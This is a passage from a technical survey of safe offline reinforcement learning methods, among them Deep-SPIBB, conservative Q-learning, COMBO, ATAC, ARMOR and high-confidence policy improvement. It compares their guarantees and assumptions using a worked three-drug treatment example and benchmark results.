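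Deep-SPIBB also allows separate budgets for training and deployment. The training budget, ε_train, limits the policy used to compute the training targets for Q̂, and the deployment budget, ε_eval, limits the policy used after training. A small ε_train keeps doubtful values out of the targets, while a larger ε_eval still lets the final policy depart from the baseline. At ε_train = 0, Q̂ estimates the value of the behaviour policy, and the method is a form of one-step learning, which improves the policy only once.

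### What the methods become at their extreme settings

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare methods by what each becomes at either extreme of its caution setting. The methods include the value penalty, conservative Q-learning and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which considers an action only if its estimated behaviour probability is at least τ times that of the most common action.

| Method | Most cautious setting | Least cautious setting |
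|---|---|---|
| Value penalty | Seeks the lowest estimated uncertainty (α → ∞) | Maximises Q̂ freely (α = 0) |
| Conservative Q-learning | Always takes the most common logged action (α → ∞) | Maximises Q̂ freely (α = 0) |
| BCQ | Always takes the most common logged action (τ = 1) | Maximises Q̂ freely (τ = 0) |
| Deep-SPIBB, one budget | Copies the behaviour policy (ε = 0) | Maximises Q̂ freely (ε → ∞) |
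| Deep-SPIBB, two budgets | Copies the behaviour policy (ε_eval = 0) | Maximises Q̂ freely (both → ∞) |

All of them become ordinary, incautious learning at one end, but the value penalty differs from the rest at the other. As α grows, the penalty dominates the adjusted reward r − αû, and in the limit the policy minimises expected uncertainty regardless of the task. Laroche and colleagues observed something similar with a robust MDP, whose policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal.

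A policy of this kind at least stays where its consequences are well known if the uncertainty estimates are accurate, but if they are inaccurate, it favours the pairs whose uncertainty is most underestimated. Lowering α does not help if the same pairs also have inflated values, because the policy then chooses them for their values. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that there may be no α that gives a safe policy, while fallback can always recover the performance of the behaviour policy if ε is small enough, however poor the uncertainty estimates are.

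The last claim holds if every estimate in a state is at least some u_min > 0, because the policy can then move at most ε/(2u_min) of probability there. As ε shrinks, the policy approaches the baseline, whatever else is wrong with the estimates. But if two actions both have an estimated uncertainty of exactly zero, probability can move freely between them even at ε = 0.

Returning the old policy achieves little in itself, since not deploying a new one has the same result. The practical value of fallback depends on the intermediate settings, where the policy has changed slightly and may or may not have improved.

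### A worked example

Suppose doctors choose among three drugs for one type of patient, and a neural network has estimated each drug's value from 1,000 records. The estimates are correct for drugs A and B but far too high for drug C, which is rarely used. Let û = 1/√n, so that c = 1.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Estimated value | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
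| Records | 800 | 190 | 10 |
| Correct û | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.316 |

The physicians choose the drugs in proportion to the records, so the behaviour policy earns 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.19 × 0.7 = 0.613.

With correct uncertainties, a value penalty picks drug B and earns 0.70 when α is between about 0.82 and 2.69. Below that range, the overrated drug C has the highest score and the policy earns 0. Above it, drug A has the highest score because it has the most records, and the policy earns 0.60, slightly less than the physicians.

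Fallback with ε = 0.05 moves probability from A to B, because that gives the largest gain in estimated value per unit of budget. Each unit of probability moved uses 0.035 + 0.073 = 0.108 of the budget, so 0.46 can be moved. The new probabilities of A, B and C are 0.34, 0.65 and 0.01, and the policy earns about 0.66. The best setting, ε ≈ 0.086, moves all of A's probability to B and earns 0.693, which is short of 0.70 because the policy still prescribes drug C one time in a hundred. Fallback also has a limited useful range, since above about ε = 0.11 so much probability goes to drug C that the policy earns less than the physicians.

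Now suppose the uncertainty estimator mistakes drug C for a well-known drug and gives it û = 0.02. Its penalised score is 0.9 − 0.02α, which is higher than the other two scores at every α ≥ 0, so the penalty always earns 0. Fallback also moves probability towards drug C, and each unit moved from A now costs only 0.055. The results depend on the budget:

| Setting | Return with correct û | Return with û = 0.02 for drug C |
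|---|---|---|
| Penalty, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 0.700 | 0 |
| Penalty, α = 5 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Fallback, ε = 0.05 | 0.659 | 0.090 |
| Fallback, ε = 0.01 | 0.622 | 0.505 |
| Fallback, ε = 0 | 0.613 | 0.613 |

Lowering ε leads back to the physicians' result, whereas no value of α does. But a user who chooses ε = 0.05, which works well when the estimates are correct, loses most of the value when they are wrong. Keeping the loss below 0.02 in the bad case requires an ε of no more than about 0.0018, and an ε that small gains less than 0.002 when the estimates are correct. Fallback doesn't protect a user who keeps a badly chosen ε. The user has to know to lower it, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such settings without trying the policy out remains an open problem.

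The original SPIBB behaves similarly. An uncertainty of 0.02 corresponds to 2,500 records, so with N∧ = 20 all three drugs count as well-observed and drug C gets all the probability. If N∧ is 801 or more, drugs A and B keep their old probabilities, which leaves 0.01 for drug C and reproduces the behaviour policy.

Deep-SPIBB's uncertainty formula would have prevented this error. With 1,000 visits, û(s) is 0.032, and dividing it by the square root of a probability cannot make it smaller. The formula could not have given any drug an uncertainty of 0.02 unless the estimate for the whole state had also been too low. But a value penalty could use the same formula and would avoid this error too. Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave both methods the same uncertainty estimates in their experiments, so deep-SPIBB's better results do not come from the formula alone.

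### When the baseline is poor or unknown

How well falling back works depends on the baseline policy. If the baseline makes poor decisions in situations with few records, SPIBB keeps them. If the baseline were Buckman and colleagues' mixture of expert and random treatment, SPIBB would keep much of the random treatment. In tests by Laroche and colleagues, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets when the baseline was bad and easy to improve. If the baseline never chooses an action in some state, SPIBB never will either, however good the action may be.

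SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB also take the probabilities π_b(a|s) as an input. This is reasonable if an earlier program produced the data, but nobody can write down the formula by which doctors choose treatments. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replace π_b with the observed frequencies n(s,a)/n(s), and with equal probabilities in states that never occur in the data. They prove that a safety guarantee for the known baseline carries over to the estimated one if the margin grows by

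[2R_max/(1 − γ)] √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

where N is the number of recorded trajectories and R_max the largest reward. The accepted probability of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. One step of the proof bounds an error as if the estimated baseline were independent of the data behind it, on the informal argument that the dependence can only make the error smaller.

In the problem with 25 states and 4 actions, with δ′ = 0.025, about 63,000 trajectories limit this extra term to a tenth of the maximum return. That is a lot of data, but much less than Theorem 2 requires. Unlike the margin in Theorem 2, the extra term does not shrink when the user chooses a more cautious setting. Simão and colleagues point out that it cannot, because otherwise one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had generated it, and expect to improve on that policy.

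In the extreme-settings argument, ε = 0 therefore returns an estimate of the behaviour policy, which may perform noticeably worse than the original. In the simulated helicopter task, Simão and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a baseline whose average return was 2.27. The imitation averaged 1.88 when it learned from 10,000 recorded steps and 1.47 when it learned from 3,000. An imitation based on pseudocounts did worse, averaging 1.26 and 1.22. Soft-SPIBB more than made up for these losses on average, but only by changing the policy, which requires uncertainty estimates good enough to guide the changes.

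Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that errors in π̂_b are less of a concern than errors in the uncertainty estimates. Predicting which of a few actions a physician will take in a given state is ordinary supervised learning. It should be easier than estimating uncertainty over all combinations of states and actions, which implicitly requires a model of how often each combination occurs. This is plausible, but the helicopter results show that estimating π̂_b can still go wrong. If π̂_b overestimates how often physicians use a drug, deep-SPIBB both starts from a policy that prescribes the drug too often and treats the drug as better known than it is.

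### Changing only well-supported decisions

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, avoid estimating the behaviour policy by leaving most decisions to the people who made them before. Their method, Decision Points RL (DPRL), permits an action in a state only if it meets two conditions:

- the data contain at least N∧ trials of it;
- the average return after those trials is at least as high as the average return from that state overall.

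A state with at least one such action is a decision point, where the method recommends one of the permitted actions. In all other states it defers to the physician, who decides as usual. The method therefore does not need to imitate the physician, as long as the physician is still present. This suits a tool that advises doctors, but a program that replaces an earlier controller would still need a copy of that controller to fall back on.

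In the example with three drugs and a threshold of 50, DPRL would exclude drug C for lack of trials and drug A for its below-average results. It would recommend drug B and earn 0.70, as much as a well-tuned penalty. DPRL uses plain counts, so it doesn't rely on a learned uncertainty estimate that could be wrong.

To plan several steps ahead, the method treats everything between one decision point and the next as a single transition and estimates its outcome by averaging over the recorded trajectories, including data from sparsely visited states. In a small example from Sharma and colleagues, one action at the start leads into a "forest" of good states, another into a forest of bad states, and a third down a safe but mediocre road that the behaviour policy usually takes. Each state in the good forest has few visits, so a value penalty discourages the policy from going there. But the data contain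 many trials of the action that leads into the good forest, and their average return is enough to show that this action is best.

The guarantee is also tighter than SPIBB's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − [V_max/(1 − γ)] √( (1/N∧) ln(C(N∧)/δ) )

where C(N∧) is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ records. The total number of states and actions does not appear, so a large problem in which the physicians keep to a few well-worn paths costs nothing extra. For the problem with 25 states and 4 actions, a margin of a tenth of the maximum return needs about 300,000 visits per pair even if all 100 pairs qualify, compared with 33 million for SPIBB. This is still far above the thresholds that people use. At N∧ = 50, the formula allows a loss of nearly eight times the maximum return.

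When states are continuous, the method counts the records within a distance r of the current state and averages their returns. The bound then grows by three times the largest error from treating these neighbours as equivalent. Choosing how to measure distance therefore requires defining how similar two patients are, a difficulty that pseudocounts also face. This version also looks only one decision ahead.

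Sharma and colleagues applied it to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, with N∧ = 50. The resulting policy fell back on the physicians' behaviour in more than 95 per cent of cases. They see this as an advantage, because a doctor can review a few proposed changes much faster than a whole new policy.

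## The case for doing without explicit uncertainty estimates

Value penalties and deep-SPIBB both use an uncertainty estimate for each state or state-action pair, and both can fail when that estimate is wrong. Other methods avoid this risk by building caution into the training loss, or into the way they choose and compare policies, without computing such an estimate. They still need a caution setting, however, and they rest on other assumptions that can be just as hard to check.

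### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds one term to the loss that trains the value function. For problems with a limited number of actions, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, minimise

α { E_s[ log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) ] − E_{s,a}[ Q(s,a) ] } + ½ E_{s,a}[ (Q(s,a) − y)² ]

where all averages are over the logged data and y = r + γQ̂(s′,a′) is the usual training target. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the first term pushes down whichever actions currently have the highest values. The second pushes the logged actions back up. For an action that is common in the data the two forces roughly cancel, while a rare action with a high value is pushed down much more than up.

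If every state-action pair has its own value, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows the size of the effect:

Q(s,a) = ȳ(s,a) − α [ p(a|s) / π̂_b(a|s) − 1 ]

Here ȳ is the average target, π̂_b(a|s) is the fraction of records in state s with action a, and p(a|s), which is proportional to exp Q(s,a), is a policy that favors actions with higher estimated values. The penalty depends on how much more often p would choose the action than the physicians did.

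The three drugs in the earlier example have 800, 190 and 10 records. Suppose their average targets are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, with the last inflated because drug C leads to states whose values are too high. With α = 0.05, CQL learns values of about 0.63, 0.64 and −0.05, so it picks drug B and earns 0.70. It picks drug B for any α between about 0.006 and 0.06. With a smaller α it picks drug C, and with a larger one it picks drug A, the most common choice. CQL uses no uncertainty estimator, whereas a value penalty earned nothing at any setting once its estimator had wrongly rated drug C as well known.

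Kumar and colleagues prove that for large enough α, the average learned value of a policy is a lower bound on its true value in every logged state. An earlier form of the loss, without the term that raises the values of logged actions, gives a lower bound for every action, but this is more pessimistic than necessary because choosing a policy only requires a bound on the average.

### Filtering actions and improving only once

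Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts which actions the policy can choose, without changing their estimated values. In the version for a few discrete actions, any threshold τ between 0.013 and 0.23 would exclude drug C and keep drug B. Continuous actions, such as doses, cannot be listed and filtered this way. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) uses a simplified form that draws M actions from an imitation of the behaviour policy and takes the one with the highest Q̂. With M = 1 this is imitation. An action that physicians choose one time in a hundred has a 10 per cent chance of appearing among 10 draws and a 63 per cent chance among 100, so a smaller M is more cautious. The filter can be no more accurate than the imitation it relies on.

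The same paper argues that much of the trouble comes from repeatedly estimating the value of the current policy and then improving that policy. Most methods do this, so after the first round they have to evaluate a policy that did not produce the data. One-step learning estimates Q for the behaviour policy, using next actions a′ that the behaviour policy would choose, and improves on that policy only once. Its training targets therefore never depend on the value of an action that only the new policy would take.

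Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues compared one-step, multi-step and continually alternating versions of the same algorithm on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, mostly from simulated robots. D4RL scores are scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. On data from a mediocre policy for a one-legged hopping robot, the one-step version scored 83.3, the multi-step version 53.0 and the alternating version 54.2. They give two reasons for the gap. As a policy moves further from the data, fewer records are relevant to estimating its value. Each round of optimisation also favours overestimates, and these errors carry over to the next round because it reuses the same data.

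On data from random behaviour, the order reversed. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, one step scored 6.9 and continual alternation scored 16.3. One step from a random policy doesn't get far, and random data cover many actions, so later evaluations are more reliable. The paper recommends continual alternation when the dataset is large and coverage is good. Its settings for each algorithm were chosen from six candidates by running the resulting policies in the simulator, which an offline user cannot do.

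One-step learning still needs a limit on the improvement. If Q̂ for the behaviour policy overrates drug C, a single unrestricted improvement is enough to choose it. According to *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values over several rounds of improvement but, like one-step learning, evaluates only actions from the data.

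*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, September 2026) looks at a different sense of "one step". It starts from an algorithm that maximises estimated value minus the squared distance from the logged actions, with a setting T that fixes how far the policy may move. It then splits this movement into K stages, each with its own policy network, and ties each network to the previous one instead of to the data. On nine D4RL tasks with T between 1.5 and 10, the average score was 41.9 with one stage and 79.9 with four. The scores differed little at smaller T.

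Several small steps widened the range of workable settings, but apparently not because each stage starts from the previous one, since tying all the later networks to the first worked about equally well on average. A more likely reason is that the first network in a chain moves only a quarter as far and also supplies the actions for the training targets, though Choi and colleagues do not establish this. Deep-SPIBB's small training budget has the same purpose. The user still has to choose T. Choi and colleagues identified the good range only after seeing the scores, and they got mixed results when they chose T on two of the robots and applied it to the third.

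### Why COMBO dropped model uncertainty

MOPO and MOReL use networks to estimate where a learned model of the environment is wrong. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) tested MOPO's measure, the widest range that any network in the ensemble predicts, on two tasks in which the robot had to do something new. HalfCheetah had to jump, although its data came from a task that rewarded running, and a four-legged robot had to run at an angle. In both tasks, a straight line fitted to the uncertainty estimates predicted the model's true errors poorly.

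This evidence covers only one measure on two tasks, both chosen because they lead away from the data, and it leaves out the disagreement between networks that MOReL uses. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* assesses some penalties more favourably. Even so, the failure matters because a cautious method most needs its uncertainty estimate when the policy leaves the data.

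COMBO keeps the learned model and replaces the uncertainty penalty with CQL's idea. It lowers the values of pairs that the policy reaches in simulation and raises those of logged pairs. With a separate value for each pair, the penalty is

β [ d_sim(s,a) − d_log(s,a) ] / d_train(s,a)

where d_sim is the pair's share of the simulated experience, d_log its share of the logged data, and d_train its share of the mixture of both on which the values are trained. Unlike CQL, this also penalises unfamiliar states. On the jumping task COMBO's return was 5,309, against 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. On a third task, a robot arm had to close a door after its data had rewarded opening it. COMBO succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts, MOPO in 66 and MOReL in 43.

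Yu and colleagues also prove a form of safe policy improvement. Their margin ζ grows with the sampling error and the learned model's error, and shrinks in proportion to β. The proof assumes that the new policy incurs a larger average penalty than the behaviour policy, which they consider reasonable because the behaviour policy produced the data. COMBO does not estimate the model's error for each pair, but β still has to be large enough to cover it. Yu and colleagues choose β without trial runs, by taking the setting that gives simulated pairs the lowest values relative to logged ones. This guards against overestimation but does not show that the guarantee holds.

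### ATAC's two-player game

ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic) has the strongest guarantee of the methods in this group. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set it up as a game between a policy π and a critic f, which is a candidate value function. The policy moves first, and the critic responds with values that make the policy look as bad as possible compared with the logged behaviour. Write f(s,π) for the average of f over the actions that π chooses in s. Two quantities define the game:

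L(π,f) = E[ f(s,π) − f(s,a) ]

B(π,f) = E[ ( f(s,a) − (T^π f)(s,a) )² ]

The averages are over the states and actions that the behaviour policy visits, and T^π f is the right-hand side of the usual recursion, the expected value of r + γf(s′,π). L is the apparent advantage of π over the logged actions, and B measures how badly f contradicts the logged rewards and transitions. ATAC looks for

π̂ ∈ argmax_π L(π, f_π), where f_π ∈ argmin_f [ L(π,f) + β B(π,f) ]

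The evidence constrains the critic less when β is small, so here, unlike in COMBO, a smaller β means more caution. At β = 0, rewards have no effect on the critic. Any departure from the logged behaviour can then look bad under some f, so the best response is to imitate that behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues' Proposition 3 states that, with unlimited data, ρ(π̂) ≥ ρ(π_b) for every β ≥ 0. The proof has four steps:

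1. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, gives (1 − γ)[ρ(π) − ρ(π_b)] = L(π, Q^π). The true gain from switching to π is the average advantage of its choices in the states that the behaviour policy visits, measured with π's true values.
2. The true values satisfy the recursion exactly, so B(π, Q^π) = 0. The critic could therefore have chosen Q^π at no cost for inconsistency. It chose f_π instead, so L(π, f_π) + βB(π, f_π) ≤ L(π, Q^π). Since β and B are never negative, L(π, f_π) on its own is also no larger than L(π, Q^π). The score that ATAC maximises is thus a lower bound on the true gain, scaled by 1 − γ.
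3. For the behaviour policy, f(s,π_b) and f(s,a) have the same average, whatever f is. Its score is exactly zero.
4. The policy π̂ has the highest score of all the candidates, and π_b is one of them. The score of π̂ is therefore at least zero, and so is its true gain.

The critic does not have to be accurate for this to work. Step 2 only requires the true values to be among the critic's options, and in step 3 the critic's errors cancel because the behaviour policy is compared with itself.

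### Relative and absolute pessimism

Cheng and colleagues call this relative pessimism, because the critic minimises the difference between two policies. Absolute pessimism minimises the estimated return of the new policy alone. The two can be compared on the three drugs, treated as a single decision with true values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0. The data are unlimited, and the critic may assign each drug any value between 0 and 1. Because the policy moves first, the returns below belong to the policy whose score is highest once the critic has responded to it:

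| β | Return, relative pessimism | Return, absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | Anything from 0 to 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.381 |
| 10 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The physicians earn 0.613. With β = 0, the absolute critic can set every value to zero, so all policies look equally good. With β = 1, it lowers a drug's value by π/(2π_b), where π is the share of patients who receive the drug. Drug A then adds π(0.6 − π/1.6) to the policy's score, which is highest when 48 per cent of patients receive it. For drug B the best share is 13 per cent. Giving either drug to more patients would lower the score, so the remaining 39 per cent get drug C, which is worthless. Relative pessimism avoids this because it counts moving patients away from drug A as a loss. In this example, the choice between absolute and relative pessimism matters only when β is badly chosen.

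Cheng and colleagues define robust policy improvement as the ability to "maintain safe policy improvement across large and anchored hyperparameter choices". "Anchored" means that the range has a known starting point, which is β = 0 for ATAC. Fallback is also anchored, at ε = 0, but how far a user can safely move from there depends on the uncertainty estimates. For ATAC, Cheng and colleagues suggest deploying the policy at β = 0 and raising β until performance drops. This requires trials in the real environment, but in theory none of them should do much worse than the old policy until β becomes too large for the amount of data.

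### The assumptions that replace the estimate

Proposition 3 holds for any β, but only with unlimited data. With N logged steps, Cheng and colleagues prove that the loss relative to the behaviour policy is, with high probability and up to constant factors, at most

[V_max/(1 − γ)] √(d/N) + β V_max² d / [(1 − γ)N] + ε_opt

where d measures the size of the sets from which the policy and the critic come, and ε_opt is the optimisation error. The second term grows with β, so β has to be small relative to N. Too little data can therefore cause a loss even at β = 0, and a larger one at higher settings.

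To compete with the best policy that the data cover well, β should grow as N^(2/3). The remaining loss then shrinks as N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. An absolute method by Xie and colleagues from 2021 needs only four times as much, but it is difficult to implement. The method of Cheng and colleagues could match this rate by putting a hard limit on the critic's inconsistency instead of penalizing it, but it would then be just as difficult to implement.

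Three further conditions replace a valid uncertainty estimate. The first is that the critic's set of functions must contain the true value function Q^π of every candidate policy π. Otherwise step 2 fails, because the critic can no longer choose Q^π. The guarantee then weakens by an amount that grows with the error of the best available approximation, and part of that amount is multiplied by β. A richer set is more likely to contain the true value functions, but it also increases d.

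The set of policies must contain the behaviour policy, or step 4 fails. This seems to have happened on D4RL's datasets of human demonstrations with a robot hand. The demonstrators scored 207.8 at twirling a pen and 86.1 at moving a ball, while ATAC's final policy scored 53.1 and 0.1. Even with a well-tuned β, ATAC did not match the demonstrators on these datasets, and neither did any other method in the comparison. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people act on more than the current state, for example on their own previous actions, and that the policy networks cannot represent this. Physicians probably do the same, so in medicine this condition may be the first to fail.

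Optimisation must also succeed. The theory assumes a procedure for updating the policy that does almost as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight. Such a procedure has been proved efficient only for linear value functions and a simple class of policies. The neural version, which has no such proof, approximates it by training the critic at 1,000 times the policy's rate, so that the critic has nearly converged before the policy changes. If the critic stops training too early, it is not pessimistic enough, and its score may no longer be a lower bound.

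These conditions have the advantage of not requiring anyone to know which states are unfamiliar, but they are not obviously easier to verify than an uncertainty estimate. A user can compare an uncertainty estimate with errors on held-out data, whereas no simple test shows that a set of neural networks contains the true value function of every policy.

### ARMOR and other baselines

ATAC compares the new policy with the one that produced the data, but an organisation may want to improve on a different policy. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed a successor, ARMOR, that accepts any reference policy π_ref. Its adversary chooses a model of the environment instead of a value function:

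π̂ ∈ argmax_π min_{M ∈ 𝓜_α} [ ρ(π,M) − ρ(π_ref,M) ]

The set 𝓜_α contains every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and α sets how much worse the fit may be. The method chooses the policy π that maximizes the worst-case difference in return between π and the reference policy π_ref over the models in 𝓜_α. If the true environment is in 𝓜_α, the chosen policy does at least as well there as π_ref, and the proof is shorter than ATAC's. The worst-case difference is a lower bound on the true one, and its maximum is at least zero because π = π_ref gives a difference of zero in every model.

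Petrik and colleagues found this comparison under the same transitions too hard to compute exactly. ARMOR approximates it by training a single neural model, rather than an ensemble, against the policy. Its guarantee therefore depends on how well that training works, and Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the model is too weak an adversary.

The reference policy may even take actions that the data do not contain. In one small example, a corridor has a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1.0 at the right. The logged behaviour always goes left and the reference policy always goes right. A method that uses only the data goes left. ARMOR goes right because the right end is valuable in some model that fits the data, and in that model only copying the reference avoids doing worse than it. ARMOR would copy a bad reference just as closely wherever the data give no information.

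Bhardwaj and colleagues tested ARMOR on 14 D4RL datasets, with an imitation of an expert as the reference policy. ARMOR did no worse than the reference on any of them and did clearly better on 5. They counted ARMOR as no worse if the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient criterion.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

An offline method's safe performance may not be due entirely to its pessimism. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies, many of them with the true rewards replaced by zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. On several datasets for the hopping robot, the offline algorithm ATAC still learned from these false rewards to move forward without falling. The resulting policies often performed better than the behaviour policy, and in a few cases better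 than those ATAC learned from the true rewards.

Li and colleagues' explanation depends on both the algorithm and the data. A pessimistic method treats anything outside the data as bad, so it favors policies that stay inside the data for a long time, whatever the rewards are. They call this a survival instinct. In the hopping data, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the long trajectories are the successful ones, and a policy that stays within the data has to keep hopping. Imitation does not have this effect because it also copies the steps that lead to a fall.

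The effect disappears when the data lack this bias. HalfCheetah's trajectories all have the same length, and policies trained on these datasets with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation, except when the data came from an expert. Diverse data also weakened the effect, because they offer many ways to stay within the data, including bad ones. Some methods benefited less than others. With wrong rewards, CQL failed almost completely on the datasets for a two-legged walking robot.

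So part of the safety that these methods show on benchmarks comes from the decision about when to stop recording. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, to distinguish the effect of the rewards from that of the dataset. The finding does not favour methods without uncertainty estimates in particular, because their theory also covers MOPO and MOReL. They also demonstrate the effect in a small grid with pessimistic value iteration, which estimates uncertainty from counts.

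They warn that the bias can also be harmful, in which case even correct rewards may not lead to good behaviour. In hospital data, for example, patients who recover quickly leave early. If their records end at discharge, a policy that tends to stay within the data may learn to keep patients in hospital.

### What a uniform penalty ignores

The penalties in CQL and ATAC depend on the proportions of actions within a state, not on how often the state occurs. If each state-action pair has its own value and the values are not limited, ATAC's critic lowers the value of an action by [π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1]/(2β), because the number of visits to the state cancels out. Both methods therefore penalize a given change of policy equally in a state with 25 records and in one with 40,000.

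If the policy departs from the data to the same degree in every state, the α required by Kumar and colleagues' theorem is proportional to 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of records for the least-visited state. A single α large enough for the state with 25 records is then 40 times larger than the state with 40,000 needs. If the user lowers α to suit the common states, the guarantee no longer covers the rare ones.

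In the drug example, suppose the records number 80,000, 19,000 and 1,000, and drug C's true value is 0.9. A thousand trials are enough to establish this, and a count-based penalty with α = 1 chooses drug C. CQL with α = 0.05 still assigns drug C a value of about −0.05, because the proportions have not changed, and chooses drug B. Kumar and colleagues note that α can be smaller when there are more data, but a user can only lower it for all states at once. Buckman and colleagues make this objection to proximal methods, and it applies fully to CQL, whose uniform penalty amounts to an uncertainty estimate that treats all states as equally well known.

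Deep-SPIBB's ensemble is meant to estimate uncertainty for each state. Defenders of CQL or ATAC can reply that these estimates help only if they are accurate. If the ensemble assigns low uncertainty to an unfamiliar state, it loosens the limit on the policy where errors do the most damage. A uniform penalty wastes data in common states but never relaxes in rare ones. Which problem is worse depends on how often learned estimates rank the uncertainty of states incorrectly, and theory alone cannot settle that.

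## The case for a separate test before deployment

Value penalties, fallback and conservative training all rely on the learning algorithm for safety. With a separate test, developers can train a policy by any method, estimate its return from data not used in training, and deploy it only if the estimate is high enough. Bad uncertainty estimates may still lead the algorithm to produce a bad policy, but the test should prevent its deployment.

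### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a minimum return ρ_min, usually the estimated return of the old policy, and an acceptable probability of failure δ. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the recorded trajectories, with one fifth for training and four fifths for testing.
2. Use the training data to find a single candidate policy.
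3. Use the test data to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with confidence 1 − δ. If the bound is at least ρ_min, return the candidate. Otherwise report that there is no solution, and keep the old policy.

The test data come from the old policy, so step 3 has to correct for the difference between the two policies. Importance sampling does this by weighting each trajectory τ. With returns R(τ) scaled to between 0 and 1, the weighted return is

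X(τ) = R(τ) × ∏_t [ π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t) ]

If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to choose the actions recorded in a trajectory, that trajectory's return counts three times. The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return. Computing it requires the old policy's action probabilities, π_b, but no value function or model of the environment. But if the new policy takes actions that the old one never takes, their outcomes count as zero, so the estimate tends to be too low.

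An average can still be high by luck. Thomas and colleagues therefore cap each weighted return at c, giving Y = min(X, c), and compute

lower bound = Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)] − √( 2 s² ln(2/δ) / n )

where n is the number of test trajectories, and Ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the capped values. Capping can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid. They choose c with a twentieth of the test data.

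The three drugs from earlier show how demanding this is. Suppose the candidate always prescribes drug B, which physicians give to 19 per cent of patients and which has a recovery rate of 0.7. It passes only if its lower bound exceeds the physicians' overall recovery rate of 0.613. Patients who received B get a weight of 1/0.19 = 5.26, and all others get zero. Among 1,000 test patients, 190 received B and 133 of those recovered, so the estimate is 133 × 5.26 / 1,000 = 0.70, which matches B's recovery rate. But with δ = 0.05, the lower bound is only 0.50, so the candidate fails. It would need about 4,100 test patients to pass.

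About 1,150 would be enough if the average followed a normal distribution, which is roughly true for large samples. Thomas and colleagues also tried the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test data and measures how much the average varies. In Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the strict bound allowed an improvement with 900 trajectories, and the bootstrap with as few as 50. All versions wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases, well below the permitted 5 per cent.

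### Long courses of treatment

The weights multiply at every step, so the test becomes much harder as trajectories get longer. If a course of treatment contained five such choices, only about one patient in 4,000 would have received drug B every time. All other trajectories would have a weight of zero. Even a policy that always follows the physicians' most common choice, which they make 80 per cent of the time, would match only 1.2 per cent of trajectories over 20 steps.

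*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) reports 100,000 trajectories from a 20-step version of Mountain Car, with an average weighted return of 0.191. The largest observed weighted return was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible value, so it gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a return that cannot be negative. A bound that caps large weighted returns gave 0.154. This is much tighter, but it relied on 100,000 trajectories, and few hospitals have that many records of comparable treatments.

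Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result that the data such methods need grows exponentially with the number of steps. They also compared high-confidence policy improvement with SPIBB on their small navigation grid. The best version of high-confidence policy improvement used δ = 0.9, which nominally accepts a 90 per cent chance of failure. It was still nearly safe, and its policies were far from optimal, so at δ = 0.05 the test would probably have rejected many good policies. The tests that Petrik and colleagues attach to the robust MDP and the reward-adjusted MDP never accepted a policy in these experiments.

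### Repeated tests and reused data

The confidence level applies to one test of one policy. If a developer tests two bad policies and deploys whichever passes, the probability of error can be as high as 2δ. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by testing a single candidate, but a developer whose candidate fails will usually want to try again.

They also proposed a version that repeats the procedure as new data arrive, and stated that the probability of ever accepting a bad policy was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ for k rounds in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.5 after ten rounds and 1 after twenty, at which point it guarantees nothing. A developer who plans ten rounds could keep the total at 0.05 by testing each at δ = 0.005, but the drug B policy would then need about 6,600 test patients in each round instead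 of 4,100.

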